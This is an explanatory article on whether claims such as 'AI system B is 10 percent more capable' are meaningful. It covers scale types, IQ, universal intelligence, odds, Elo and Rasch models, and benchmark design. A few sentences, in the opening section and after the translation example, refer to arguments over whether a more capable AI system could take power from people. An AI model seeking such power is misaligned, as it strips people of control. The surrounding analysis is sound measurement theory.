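# How far ahead is a more capable AI system? Percentages, scales and the size of a capability gap

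## What it means to say that one AI system is ahead of another

Comparisons between artificial intelligence (AI) systems often take the form of a percentage, as in "system B is 10 percent more capable than system A". Readers tend to take this as a measurement, like "plank B is 10 percent longer than plank A". But the sentence makes three separate claims, and with AI systems, unlike planks, any one of them can be false while the others are true. The first is that capability is one quantity, of which a system can have more or less. The second is that this quantity has a scale on which percentages make sense, as length does. The third, which is usually implied, is about what B can do to or for others, such as how much more work it will finish, how often it will beat A, or how hard it would be to restrain.

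Buyers, investors and governments want to know how far one laboratory's AI system is ahead of another's. Forecasters want a trend line they can extend into the future. Much of the argument over whether an AI system could take power from people, or whether people could keep control of a system more capable than themselves, depends on how much more capable it would be. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, lists comparison and forecasting among the reasons for a formal theory of AI measurement, and adds that engineering risk analysis needs variables whose type of scale the analyst knows.

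A system's capability is what it can reliably do on a stated set of tasks under stated conditions. General capability is capability across a wide range of tasks, and people often summarize it as one number. A capability gap is the difference in capability between two systems, leaving aside its consequences. An outcome gap is the difference in results (wins, money, power) that a capability gap produces in a given setting. Most evidence about capability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that evaluators apply to many systems.

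### Scores, abilities and the things people care about

Suppose that system A solves 50 of the 100 problems in a programming benchmark and system B solves 55. B has solved 10 percent more problems, but people who quote that figure are usually talking about the programming ability that produced the two scores, or the working software that a firm would get by using B. The scores measure performance rather than the ability behind it, and the software a firm gets also depends on many other things.

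*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account on which a machine-learning system has the capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". On this account, a system that fails a test does not necessarily lack the capability being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because the wording confused her. A language model can likewise fail such a test because it cannot produce the required answer format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it had the relevant competence. Passing a single test does not establish a capability either.

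The step from score to ability is therefore an inference, and Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, set out what it assumes. Ordinary benchmark reporting follows a model from early twentieth-century psychology, in which

observed score = true score + random error.

A long enough test recovers the true score if the errors average out to zero and are unrelated to ability. Jo and Wilson argue that this assumption fails for AI systems. A model's answers shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the instructions around it, and settings such as the amount of randomness in the output. A benchmark usually phrases each question only one way, so adding more questions in the same style will not necessarily cancel the shift. If that phrasing happens to suit B, some of B's five extra solutions are due to the phrasing. A definition of capability therefore has to include the conditions under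 which a system is tested.

A benchmark's label also doesn't establish which ability its scores reflect. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, gave 56 benchmarks to 53 models and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. Benchmarks with the same label, such as "reasoning" or "knowledge", often agreed no better than benchmarks with different labels. In some cases, a shared design, such as the task structure or the scoring format, predicted agreement better than a shared label did. The labels may be loose, or some broad ability may drive all the scores. Either way, a high score on a reasoning benchmark is weak evidence about reasoning in particular. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that each task calls on several abilities together, so an evaluator has to infer any one of them from varied performance data.

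### Ahead on which tasks?

Treating capability as one quantity causes problems when neither system is better at everything, because which one is ahead can then depend on the mix of questions. Suppose a benchmark has 100 legal questions and 100 programming questions. A answers 80 of the legal questions and 40 of the programming questions, for a total of 120. B answers 52 and 80, for a total of 132, which puts it 10 percent ahead. If the designer doubles the number of legal questions and both systems keep their success rates, A scores 200 and B scores 184, which puts A almost 9 percent ahead.

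*AI Cartography* (2026) proves that when a benchmark draws on more than one ability, two systems can have identical totals and different profiles. Perrier argues that if A beats B on some tasks and loses on others, there may be no overall ranking for a scale to represent. Neither point shows that general capability is a fiction. If systems that do well on one kind of task nearly always do well on the others, a single number loses little information, and whether they do is an empirical question. But anyone who says "B is 10 percent more capable" is assuming that they do, and is also assuming a particular mix of tasks.

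### Three kinds of scale

Even if capability is one quantity, whether percentages of it mean anything depends on what its numbers represent. Most people still use the classification of scales from Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, was responding to a British committee that had failed in seven years to agree on whether sensation can be measured. He sorted scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing what they represent. Apart from numbers that serve only as names, like those on football shirts, he distinguished ordinal, interval and ratio scales.

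| Scale | Changes that keep its statements true | What it establishes | AI example from Perrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | more or less | rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | how differences compare | a capability score from a statistical model with an arbitrary zero |
| Ratio | multiplying by a positive constant | "twice as much", "10 percent more" | training time, energy use |

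Stevens's classic example of an ordinal scale is the hardness of minerals. The common version rates topaz 8 and corundum 9 because corundum scratches topaz. Squaring every number gives 64 and 81, which keeps the minerals in the same order but raises corundum's lead from 12.5 percent to about 27 percent. The percentage depends on the choice of numbers, so it doesn't measure how much harder corundum is.

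Temperature in everyday units is an interval scale, so the ratio between two temperatures depends on where the scale's zero is. In Celsius, where zero is the freezing point of water, a day at 20 degrees comes out twice as hot as a day at 10 degrees. In Fahrenheit the same days are at 68 and 50 degrees, and the warmer one is 36 percent hotter. In kelvin, which counts from absolute zero, they are at 293 and 283, and the warmer one is about 3.5 percent hotter. Comparisons between differences are the same in all three units. The step from 20 to 40 °C is twice the step from 10 to 20 °C, and in Fahrenheit the same steps are 36 and 18 degrees.

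Many AI capability scores are at best on a scale where differences are meaningful but the zero point is arbitrary. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. The research organisation Epoch AI builds it with the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Suppose an index like this gives A 100 and B 110. Its makers could add 900 to every score, or subtract 90, without changing the differences between scores. B would lead by 1 percent after the addition, or by 100 percent after the subtraction.

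A ratio scale has a true zero, and only the size of its unit is arbitrary. A plank that is 10 percent longer than another in inches is also 10 percent longer in centimetres.

### When a percentage means something

A percentage is meaningful only if it holds under every permitted change of unit. Suppes (1959) gave an early general statement of this rule in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*. He held that a numerical statement has empirical meaning only if every permitted change of its numbers leaves its truth or falsity unchanged. In his example, whether the sun's mass is greater than a million depends on the unit, but the sun has at least ten times the mass of the earth in any unit.

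The rule applies to more than percentages. Suppes imagined a psychologist who has a test whose scores only rank people, and who divides each score by the person's age. A seven-year-old with a score of 3 gets 3/7, or 0.43, and a twelve-year-old with a score of 7 gets 7/12, or 0.58. Since the scores only rank, the psychologist could replace the 3 with a 6, which is still below 7. The seven-year-old would then get 6/7, or 0.86, and overtake the older child. The order can change in the same way when someone divides leaderboard scores by prices to compare how much capability AI systems offer per dollar.

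A statement can pass the test and still be false. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes the mathematician Fred Roberts, who observed that he could meaningfully claim to weigh more than the elephant in the zoo. The claim is false whether weight is measured in pounds or kilograms. A percentage that fails the test is neither true nor false until somebody names the unit.

Statisticians have objected to Stevens's scheme since he proposed it. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that designers of statistical software adopted it without dealing with the classical criticisms. One difficulty is that a number's scale type depends on what the number is taken to measure. The 55 problems that B solved are a count, and counts have a true zero, so "10 percent more problems solved" passes the test. If the same 55 is taken as a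 measure of programming ability, it no longer has a true zero, because a system that solves none of these problems may still be able to program a little. Stevens himself admitted that psychologists who average ordinal scores often get fruitful results, and held that such averages go wrong only to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal. That is a fair defence of averaging, but it does little to justify percentages, which need a true zero as well as equal steps.

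Capability could have a ratio scale under this rule, but somebody would have to construct one. Hernández-Orallo (2026) claims to have done so in *Artificiality's First Exam*. The test asks a system to continue sequences that follow a hidden pattern. Each possible description of a pattern is assigned a number of bits using a reference language model, with more bits for less probable wording. An item's difficulty is the number of bits in the description that has the fewest, plus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to work out the continuation from that description. Abilities on this scale start at zero. Across twelve language models, items with higher difficulty tended to have lower success rates (a rank correlation of −0.79).

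If we accept the scale for the sake of argument, and A has an ability of 100 bits and B has 110, then B is 10 percent ahead, whatever unit we use. But each additional bit represents a doubling of the search that a general problem-solving procedure might need, so ten more bits represent 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much search. Amount of search is also a ratio scale. Both "10 percent more" and "about a thousand times as much" are therefore legitimate descriptions of the same two systems, as long as the speaker specifies the quantity being compared, which the word "capable" alone does not do. It is a separate question whether skill at continuing sequences can represent capability in general.

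### Capability gaps and outcome gaps

Some narrow capabilities, such as translation speed, have undisputed ratio scales. Suppose system A translates 100 pages a day to an acceptable standard and system B translates 110. If clients pay by the page and have unlimited work, B earns 10 percent more. If a single client hires only the faster translator, B earns everything and A earns nothing. If each system has its own client with 80 pages a day to translate, they earn the same. The capability gap is 10 percent in every case, but the outcome gap depends on how work reaches the systems and how clients pay.

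An organisation can also limit what a skilled system achieves. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) separates the difficulty of a task from the difficulty of working in an organisation where knowledge is scattered, authority is divided, and people depend on one another and want different things. The paper treats the ability to cope with such conditions as a separate dimension of performance. A system that writes better code than its rival may deliver less if it cannot find out who has to approve the change. A programming benchmark that gives every system a complete problem statement will measure the lead in coding but not this weakness.

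So even a percentage on a sound scale, for a single well-defined skill, is not enough to predict how much B will win by. Someone who argues that a system is able to take control because it is "10 percent more capable" also has to describe what the two sides compete for, what each already holds, and whether a narrow win gains as much as a wide one.

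## What IQ and formal definitions of intelligence can measure

The best-known attempt to measure general ability with one number is the intelligence quotient, or IQ. It began as a percentage and still looks like one, but percentages calculated from modern IQ scores are meaningless. Computer scientists have also proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence that gives people, animals and machines a score between 0 and 1. Percentages calculated from these scores depend on a choice that the definition leaves open.

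### The original quotient

The French psychologist Alfred Binet published the first modern intelligence test in 1905. Testers used it to find a child's mental age, the age at which the average child does equally well. Comparing mental ages by subtraction causes trouble because, as *The importance of low IQ to early diagnosis of autism* points out, equal differences in mental age are not psychologically identical at different ages. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing instead. Stern, in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence*, took 1 as the normal value and noted that American psychologists multiplied by 100:

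IQ = mental age ÷ actual age × 100

A six-year-old who performs like an average eight-year-old has an IQ of 133. A ten-year-old with the same two-year lead has an IQ of 120.

This is a real percentage of age, since both ages are in years and age has a true zero. An IQ of 120 means the child has reached the level normal for someone 20 percent older. It would mean 20 percent more intelligence only if intelligence grew in proportion to age, so that the average eight-year-old was twice as intelligent as the average four-year-old. Stern did not believe anyone could establish this. When his critic W. Peters held that mental development slows as children grow, Stern replied that the absolute shape of the curve could not be measured. The steps between age levels are equal in years, but he thought it meaningless to say that children change less, or more, between ten and eleven than between six and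 seven. Older children also acquire abilities that younger ones lack entirely, such as understanding abstract concepts.

The quotient was imprecise even as a percentage of age. Stern reported American results in which a child's score changed by more than five points on retesting about half the time. A 5 percent gap between two children was therefore no larger than the typical gap between two tests of the same child.

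The quotient doesn't work for adults. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* explains that average mental-age scores converge from adolescence on, while actual age keeps rising. Psychologists in the 1920s disagreed about when growth stops. Decroly, in *At what Age does Intelligence cease to Develop?*, contrasted American group tests, which put the end at 13 or 14, with the work of the London examiner Cyril Burt, who had devised tests for children of 16. If performance levels off at 16, the average 32-year-old has a mental age of 16 and an IQ of 50. Testers can bring the average adult's IQ back to 100 by dividing every adult's mental age by 16, but adults in the upper half still have no mental age to divide. Someone who does better than the average 16-year-old also does better than the average 30- or 50-year-old, so their score doesn't match the norm for any age.

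### Scores that record rarity

Modern tests don't use mental age. The tester compares a person's result with those of a sample of people of about the same age, and converts the person's rank into a position on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean. Someone who does better than about 84 percent of the sample is one standard deviation above the mean and gets 115. Psychologists call this score a deviation IQ, though it is no longer a quotient of one age divided by another.

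The mean of 100 on a deviation IQ scale is a convention, so a person with an IQ of 150 is not "50 percent smarter" than a person with an IQ of 100. Test makers could set the mean at 0 without changing anything else. The two people would then score 50 and 0, and the percentage increase from 0 to 50 is undefined.

The spread of IQ scores is also a convention. According to *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children*, test makers usually set the standard deviation at 15 but occasionally at 16 or 24. The same person can therefore score 30 percent above average on one test and 48 percent above on another.

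| IQ with a standard deviation of 15 | Same rank with a standard deviation of 24 | People who score this high or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 124 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 148 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 172 | 1 in 741 |
| 160 | 196 | 1 in 31,600 |
| 175 | 220 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 244 | 1 in 1 billion |

The last column is the same across these conventions. A deviation score indicates how rare a performance is among humans. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 145 to 160 are both 15 points because the test makers fitted ranks to a bell curve, so their equal size is no reason to think they represent the same amount of extra ability.

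The number of people alive also limits how high an IQ score can meaningfully go. About 8 billion people are alive, and a rarity of one in 8 billion corresponds to an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 200 would belong to one person in roughly 76 billion, so there aren't enough people to give such a score meaning as a rank. In practice the limit is much lower. A random sample of 3,000 people will contain about one person above 150 and probably nobody above 160, so a test maker with such a sample has to extrapolate to assign higher scores.

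### Giving an IQ to a machine

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that even if we knew a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do. Taken literally, that score is about 424 standard deviations above the human mean, a rarity of one in a number with almost 39,000 digits. Bostrom added that such an AI might not even have the general intelligence of a normal adult, since it could be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms for answering test questions.

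The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) had raised the same difficulty in *Universal Intelligence*. Testers can assume that a person who does well on an IQ test is able to do more than complete number series and spot patterns in shapes, but a machine might be just a collection of programs for those tasks. IQ is useful for people because their test scores are linked to wider ability, and researchers would have to establish that link separately for machines.

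In August 2026 a blogger tried to give AI systems an IQ-equivalent in mathematics by working out how rare it is for a human to match their performance. The blogger started from about 4.1 million Americans in each birth year. Six students a year make the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, so about one American in 680,000 makes the team, which corresponds to an IQ of 170. The blogger estimated that one American every two years gets a perfect score, or one in 8 million, which corresponds to an IQ of 177. Several AI systems achieved perfect scores in July 2026, so the blogger gave them a "Math IQ" of at least 177.

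But the team has six members because the rules allow six. If they allowed twelve, membership would correspond to an IQ of 168, with no change in anyone's mathematical ability. Most young Americans also never train for the competition, so medals are rare partly because few people try for one. Scores also stop at full marks, so the method gives the same "at least 177" to a system that barely manages a perfect score and to one that could solve far harder problems. The blogger accepts that the method works only while some humans can still match the machines.

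### Does intelligence come in amounts?

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell raised a broader objection than Stern's doubts about the size of the steps between ages. In *Quantitative Science and the Definition of Measurement in Psychology* (1997), he argued that measuring something means finding how many times it contains a unit of the same kind, as a plank contains so many centimetres. This is possible only if amounts of the thing add up, so that a difference between two amounts is itself an amount. Whether mental abilities are like this is a question of fact. One person may solve harder problems than another even if there is no amount by which their abilities differ. Michell complained that psychometricians, the psychologists who design and analyse mental tests, had assumed an answer without testing it. He partly blamed Stevens, whose definition of measurement as assigning numerals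 according to rules allows almost any scoring procedure to count. In a later article he called psychometrics a pathological science because he thought it had also concealed its failure to test the assumption.

There are ways to test the assumption without already having a unit. The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey worked out in 1964 what has to be true of an ordering if two factors combine by addition. Suppose that a person's chance of solving a problem depends on the sum of the person's ability and the problem's easiness. Ann does at least as well on problem Y as Ben does on X, and Ben does at least as well on Z as Cara does on Y. In symbols:

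Ann + Y ≥ Ben + X

Ben + Z ≥ Cara + Y

Adding the two lines and cancelling Ben and Y leaves Ann + Z ≥ Cara + X. So Ann must do at least as well on Z as Cara does on X. If she reliably does worse, ability and easiness do not add as the theory requires.

Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied to Michell in *Why Psychometrics Is Not Pathological* (2004). They pointed to item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and question difficulty on one scale. These models assume that ability is a quantity and predict a pattern of right and wrong answers, which real answers can contradict. The assumption can therefore be tested, but only together with the model's other assumptions, as in much of physics.

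Michell was not persuaded. In the simplest of these models, the chance of a right answer depends on ability minus difficulty. If chance played no part, everyone would solve every problem below their ability and fail every problem above it, and we could learn only an order from the answers. All the information about distances therefore comes from chance. Michell found this paradoxical, because removing error should improve a measurement.

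Legg and Hutter note that standard IQ tests are among the most reliable tests in psychology and predict academic performance well. That is a good reason to use them, but a test can predict school results by ranking pupils correctly, whether or not intelligence is a quantity. Even if Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right, that does little to support "50 percent smarter", because item response models in their usual form fix the differences between abilities but leave the zero point arbitrary.

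### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a score that needs no comparison group. IQ is scored relative to a human population, but the population of machines keeps changing, and some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude. Legg and Hutter began by defining intelligence informally as a measure of an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives information and acts on it. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that signals how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and receives a reward when it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. A more flexible agent will notice if the coins are biased and change its guess.

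The formal definition adds up the agent's success over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some reference machine, an idealised general-purpose computer.
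- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- Υ(π) (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Since E is infinite, the environments cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The principle is advice about which explanation to believe, and that does not by itself justify using it to decide which successes count most. A total dominated by simple environments may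 be a poor guide to how an agent will do in a complicated world.

The definition handles some cases sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, excels in one environment with a small weight and fails almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter conclude that it has less universal intelligence than a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, analyse a version in which the reward in each environment runs from 0 to 1. An agent's score is its expected reward in an environment drawn at random according to the weights. A score of 0.6 means 60 percent of the highest conceivable reward, not that the agent solves 60 percent of problems or has 60 percent of a person's intelligence. No agent scores exactly 0 or 1, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does and others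 always give the full reward.

An agent that picked its actions to avoid reward as skilfully as possible would have the lowest score on this scale, and Leike and Hutter observe that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high. Agents that act at random score about one half if the weights are suitably symmetric, so 0 is not a true zero of intelligence. If two agents score 0.55 and 0.605, the second can expect 10 percent more reward, but its lead over random behaviour is more than twice the first agent's (0.105 against 0.05).

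### Changing the reference machine

The formula gives a definite number only after somebody has chosen the reference machine. A program that is short on one machine may be longer on another, so the weights change with the machine. Here is a miniature version with three environments and two agents:

| Environment | Reward of A | Reward of B | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
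| X | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 1/32 | 1/32 |

On machine 1, A scores 0.250 and B scores 0.231, so A is 8 percent ahead. On machine 2, A scores 0.200 and B scores 0.281, so B is about 41 percent ahead. The agents behave the same way in both cases, but two of the programs have changed in length by a single bit.

Changing the machine can change the weights only by a limited amount. Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other by running a translating program, so the change adds at most the length of that program to any environment's complexity. But a 20-bit translator allows a weight to change by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter admitted that the relative intelligence of agents can depend on the machine, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. The ranking of their own example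 agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

Leike and Hutter proved that an agent's intelligence score can depend almost entirely on how the test environments are weighted. In one construction, an environment looks only at the agent's first action. One action leads to full reward forever, and the other leads to no reward forever. They give this environment 99.9 percent of the weight and divide the rest among all the others. Every agent that starts with the rewarded action then scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the other action scores below 0.001. If one takes the ratio seriously, the first group is about a thousand times as intelligent as the second. Swapping the consequences of the two actions reverses the result.

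The same trick works against AIXI, a theoretical agent (no computer could run it) that gets the highest possible score when it and the test use the same machine. Putting the zero reward behind whatever action AIXI takes first can bring its score arbitrarily close to 0, while the best score available is close to 1. Conversely, for any policy that a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, some choice of machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the top.

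One could reject such machines as unnatural, which is what Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines behind their main examples, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. They describe Markus Müller's attempt to find a natural machine by considering how easily machines simulate each other, which failed because the distribution he was looking for does not exist. One could insist on short translators to and from an approved machine, but somebody would still have to choose that machine. Short translators do not guarantee good behaviour either. One of the paper's rigged machines gives an agent zero reward forever if it departs from a given policy, which keeps the agent on that policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, any program written for the ordinary machine needs about ten extra bits to run on this one.

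By Suppes's rule, neither "10 percent more universally intelligent" nor "more universally intelligent" has meaning until the speaker names the reference machine. IQ does better, since changing its mean or standard deviation never changes who is ahead. Researchers could agree on one machine, as governments agreed on the metre, but which system ranks higher could still depend on that choice, whereas the choice of the metre doesn't affect which of two planks is longer.

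Nobody can calculate an exact score even on an agreed machine, because no program can work out Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that this makes a practical test hard to build. Legg and Hutter suggested generating environments at random and averaging the agent's results, which again requires a machine to run the programs on. They did not know how well a person would do, and thought people might not score far above some learning algorithms because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses. There is therefore also no human score against which to express an AI system's universal intelligence as a percentage.

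## How one pair of test results yields several different percentages

Suppose system A solves 90 of the 100 questions on a test and system B solves 95. Because these results are counts, we can legitimately calculate percentages from them. But several different percentages are legitimate, and the largest is about twenty times the smallest.

| B compared with A | Calculation | Question |
|---|---|---|
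| 5 percentage points ahead | 95 − 90 | How many more of every 100 questions does B solve? |
| 5.6 percent higher score | 95 ÷ 90 = 1.056 | How much more successful work does B produce? |
| 50 percent fewer errors | (10 − 5) ÷ 10 | How much less is there to repair? |
| 2.1 times the odds of success | (95 ÷ 5) ÷ (90 ÷ 10) = 19 ÷ 9 | How much better is B's ratio of successes to failures? |
| 130 Elo points stronger | 400 × log₁₀(19 ÷ 9) | How far apart would two chess players with these odds be? |

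The right figure depends on how the answers are used. Suppose a firm gives each system 1,000 customer letters, and the success rates stay the same. If every good reply earns the same fee, B brings in 5.6 percent more. If an employee has to rewrite every bad reply, B cuts that work in half, from 100 letters to 50. The error rate matters even more in a job with many steps that must all succeed.

The direction of the comparison matters too. B makes 50 percent fewer errors than A, but A makes 100 percent more errors than B.

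### Easy questions and broken questions

The percentages also depend on questions that don't separate the two systems. Suppose 80 of the 100 questions are so easy that both systems always solve them. On the other 20, A solves 10 and B solves 15. Or suppose four of the questions have wrong answer keys, so both systems lose those marks. On the other 96, A makes six errors and B makes one.

| | All 100 questions | Without 80 easy ones | Without 4 broken ones |
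|---|---|---|---|
| B's score is higher by | 5.6 percent | 50 percent | 5.6 percent |
| B makes fewer errors by | 50 percent | 50 percent | 83 percent |
| B's odds are higher by a factor of | 2.1 | 3 | 6.3 |
| B's lead in Elo points | 130 | 191 | 321 |

Adding easy questions to a benchmark shrinks the percentage difference in scores, and adding broken questions shrinks the percentage difference in errors. Either addition also shrinks the ratio of the odds. A benchmark designer can therefore change all three figures without changing either system.

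Near the top of a test, one answer can also change the Elo lead by a large amount. If B solved 96 questions instead of 95, its odds would be 24 instead of 19, and its lead would grow from 130 to 170 points. With 99 right, the lead would be 417 points, and with 100 it would be infinite.

### Odds and log-odds

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so A's 90 percent success rate gives odds of 9 and B's 95 percent gives odds of 19. Odds have no upper limit, whereas no system can beat A's score by more than about 11 percent, because the maximum score is 100. Odds also give the same ratio whether we count successes or failures. B's odds of success are 2.1 times A's, and A's odds of failure are 2.1 times B's.

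Statisticians often use the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, which turns equal ratios between odds into equal steps. Going from 50 to 68 percent success multiplies the odds by about 2.1, as does going from 90 to 95 percent. Each is a step of about 0.75 logits, the unit of log-odds when using natural logarithms.

A has log-odds of 2.20 and B has 2.94, which is 34 percent more. But zero on this scale is as arbitrary as zero in Celsius. It is the point where a system solves half of this particular test. *Twice as hard* (Linacre, 2002) lists other places to put it, such as the average ability of the people who took the test or the difficulty of the easiest question. If we put zero where a system solves 10 percent of the test, A has 4.39 and B has 5.14, and B's lead shrinks to 17 percent.

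### Elo ratings and Bradley–Terry strength

Chess ratings are log-odds in a different unit. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, devised the rating system that the United States Chess Federation introduced in 1960. In the form most common today, a player rated D points above an opponent has

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 percent, 200 points gives 76 percent, and 400 points gives 91 percent.

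Only the difference between ratings enters the formula, so percentages of ratings are as meaningless as percentages of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A player rated 1,100 is 10 percent above one rated 1,000 and has an expected score of 64 percent against that player. A player rated 2,200 is also 10 percent above one rated 2,000, but has an expected score of 76 percent. Rating differences are meaningful only among players whose ratings come from the same pool of games.

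We can turn test results into Elo points by treating the test as an opponent. A beats it 90 percent of the time, which puts A 382 points above the test. B beats it 95 percent of the time, which puts B 512 points above it.

Behind these ratings is a quantity with a true zero. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model in 1952 in which every player has a strength, and

chance that B beats A = B's strength ÷ (A's strength + B's strength)

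A player with zero strength loses to any player with more than zero. Doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of winning against every opponent and raises their Elo rating by about 120 points. Strength is therefore on a ratio scale, so it is meaningful to say that B has 2.1 times A's strength.

The model can still be wrong about a set of players. If C is twice as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as A, then C should beat A four times for every loss. No set of strengths can describe players who beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Strength also depends on the contest. The same player who is twice as strong as an opponent in single games is nearly 2.9 times as strong in best-of-three matches.

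Ties cause a further problem when we apply the model to tests. Suppose A and B each attempt 1,000 questions of equal difficulty, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both succeed on 855 questions and both fail on 5. B alone succeeds on 95, and A alone succeeds on 45. B wins 95 of the 140 questions that only one system gets right, or 68 percent, as a lead of 130 Elo points predicts. But chess awards half a point for a draw. If we do the same for the 860 ties, B's expected score is only 52.5 percent, which corresponds to a lead of 17 points. Anyone who quotes an Elo gap between two AI systems should say what counted as a game and how ties were counted.

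### When "twice as able" has a meaning

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch built a similar model for tests, with questions in place of opponents. It is the simplest of the item response models that Michell and his critics argued about. Koch, Schulz and colleagues (1996), in *What is a Ratio Scale?*, give the form in which Rasch wrote it with ratios:

odds of a right answer = ability ÷ difficulty

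"Twice as able" then means twice the odds on every question. *Log-Odds in Sherwood Forest* illustrates the arithmetic with archers shooting at trees. Robin's odds of hitting fall from 5 on an oak to 2.5 on a larch, so the larch is twice as difficult. Will hits the oak as often as he misses it, so his odds are 1. His odds on the larch should therefore be 0.5, or 4 hits in 12 shots.

Wright and Linacre (1987), in *Dichotomous Rasch Model derived from Specific Objectivity*, derive the model from the requirement that a comparison between two people must not depend on which question the tester uses. They imagine both people attempting the same question many times and ignore the attempts where both succeed or both fail, since these show no difference. They then compare the number of times only one person succeeds with the number of times only the other does. For A and B these numbers were 95 and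 45, a ratio of 2.1, which is also the ratio of their odds. For that ratio to be the same on every question, the odds must be the product of one number for the person and one for the question. A person whose number is zero has no chance on any question, so the scale has a true zero.

The requirement holds only if all questions separate strong from weak systems equally well. *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model* (2009) describes Rasch's model as a special case of a broader one, in which questions can also differ in how sharply they separate test-takers and in how often a guess succeeds. Suppose B has 2.1 times A's odds on an ordinary question. On a question that separates test-takers twice as sharply, B has about 4.5 times A's odds (the square of the unrounded ratio), and on one that separates them half as sharply, about 1.5 times. So no single ratio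 describes the gap. More data can't determine one either, because stretching the whole ability scale and reducing every question's sharpness to match leaves the broader model's predictions unchanged.

Guessing also removes the true zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a system that guesses every answer still scores about 25 percent. If one system scores 30 percent and another 40 percent, the second has a third more correct answers. But if both guess at random on the questions they can't answer, the first can answer about 7 percent of the questions and the second 20 percent, which is three times as many.

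Even if a test meets all of Rasch's conditions, the result is a ratio of success at these questions rather than a ratio of the ability they represent. Koch and colleagues note that anyone can turn a scale of differences into a scale of ratios by choosing an origin and raising a number to the power of each score. The answers don't require us to treat odds as the amount of ability. We could use the square root of the odds instead and rewrite the formula to match. Every prediction would stay the same, but B would be 45 percent more able than A rather than 111 percent.

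This matters less for chess, where playing strength mostly means winning games, than for a mathematics test, whose users care about problems that are not on the test.

### Benchmarks without natural units

In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob (2026) argues that this gap between score and ability undermines much of what people read into graphs of AI progress. She describes most benchmarks as mixed collections of tasks with a rule for adding up the results. The designer's choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, so an early ten-point gain may represent more or less progress than a later one. She thinks such scores can roughly rank models and show when a model first manages something, but can't show that progress is slowing or that models are "more than halfway" to some human level. Vaintrob says she has no real background in benchmarking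 or statistics, but her argument follows from the rules about scales that Stevens and Suppes set out.

Her example is FrontierMath, a benchmark that had 300 difficult mathematics problems in its first three tiers. A jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems. It can also be unclear which of two models is better. In December 2025, it seemed to her that one Google model solved about 60 percent of these problems and 5 percent of those in an extra-hard fourth tier, while another solved about 40 percent of the first three tiers and 20 percent of the fourth.

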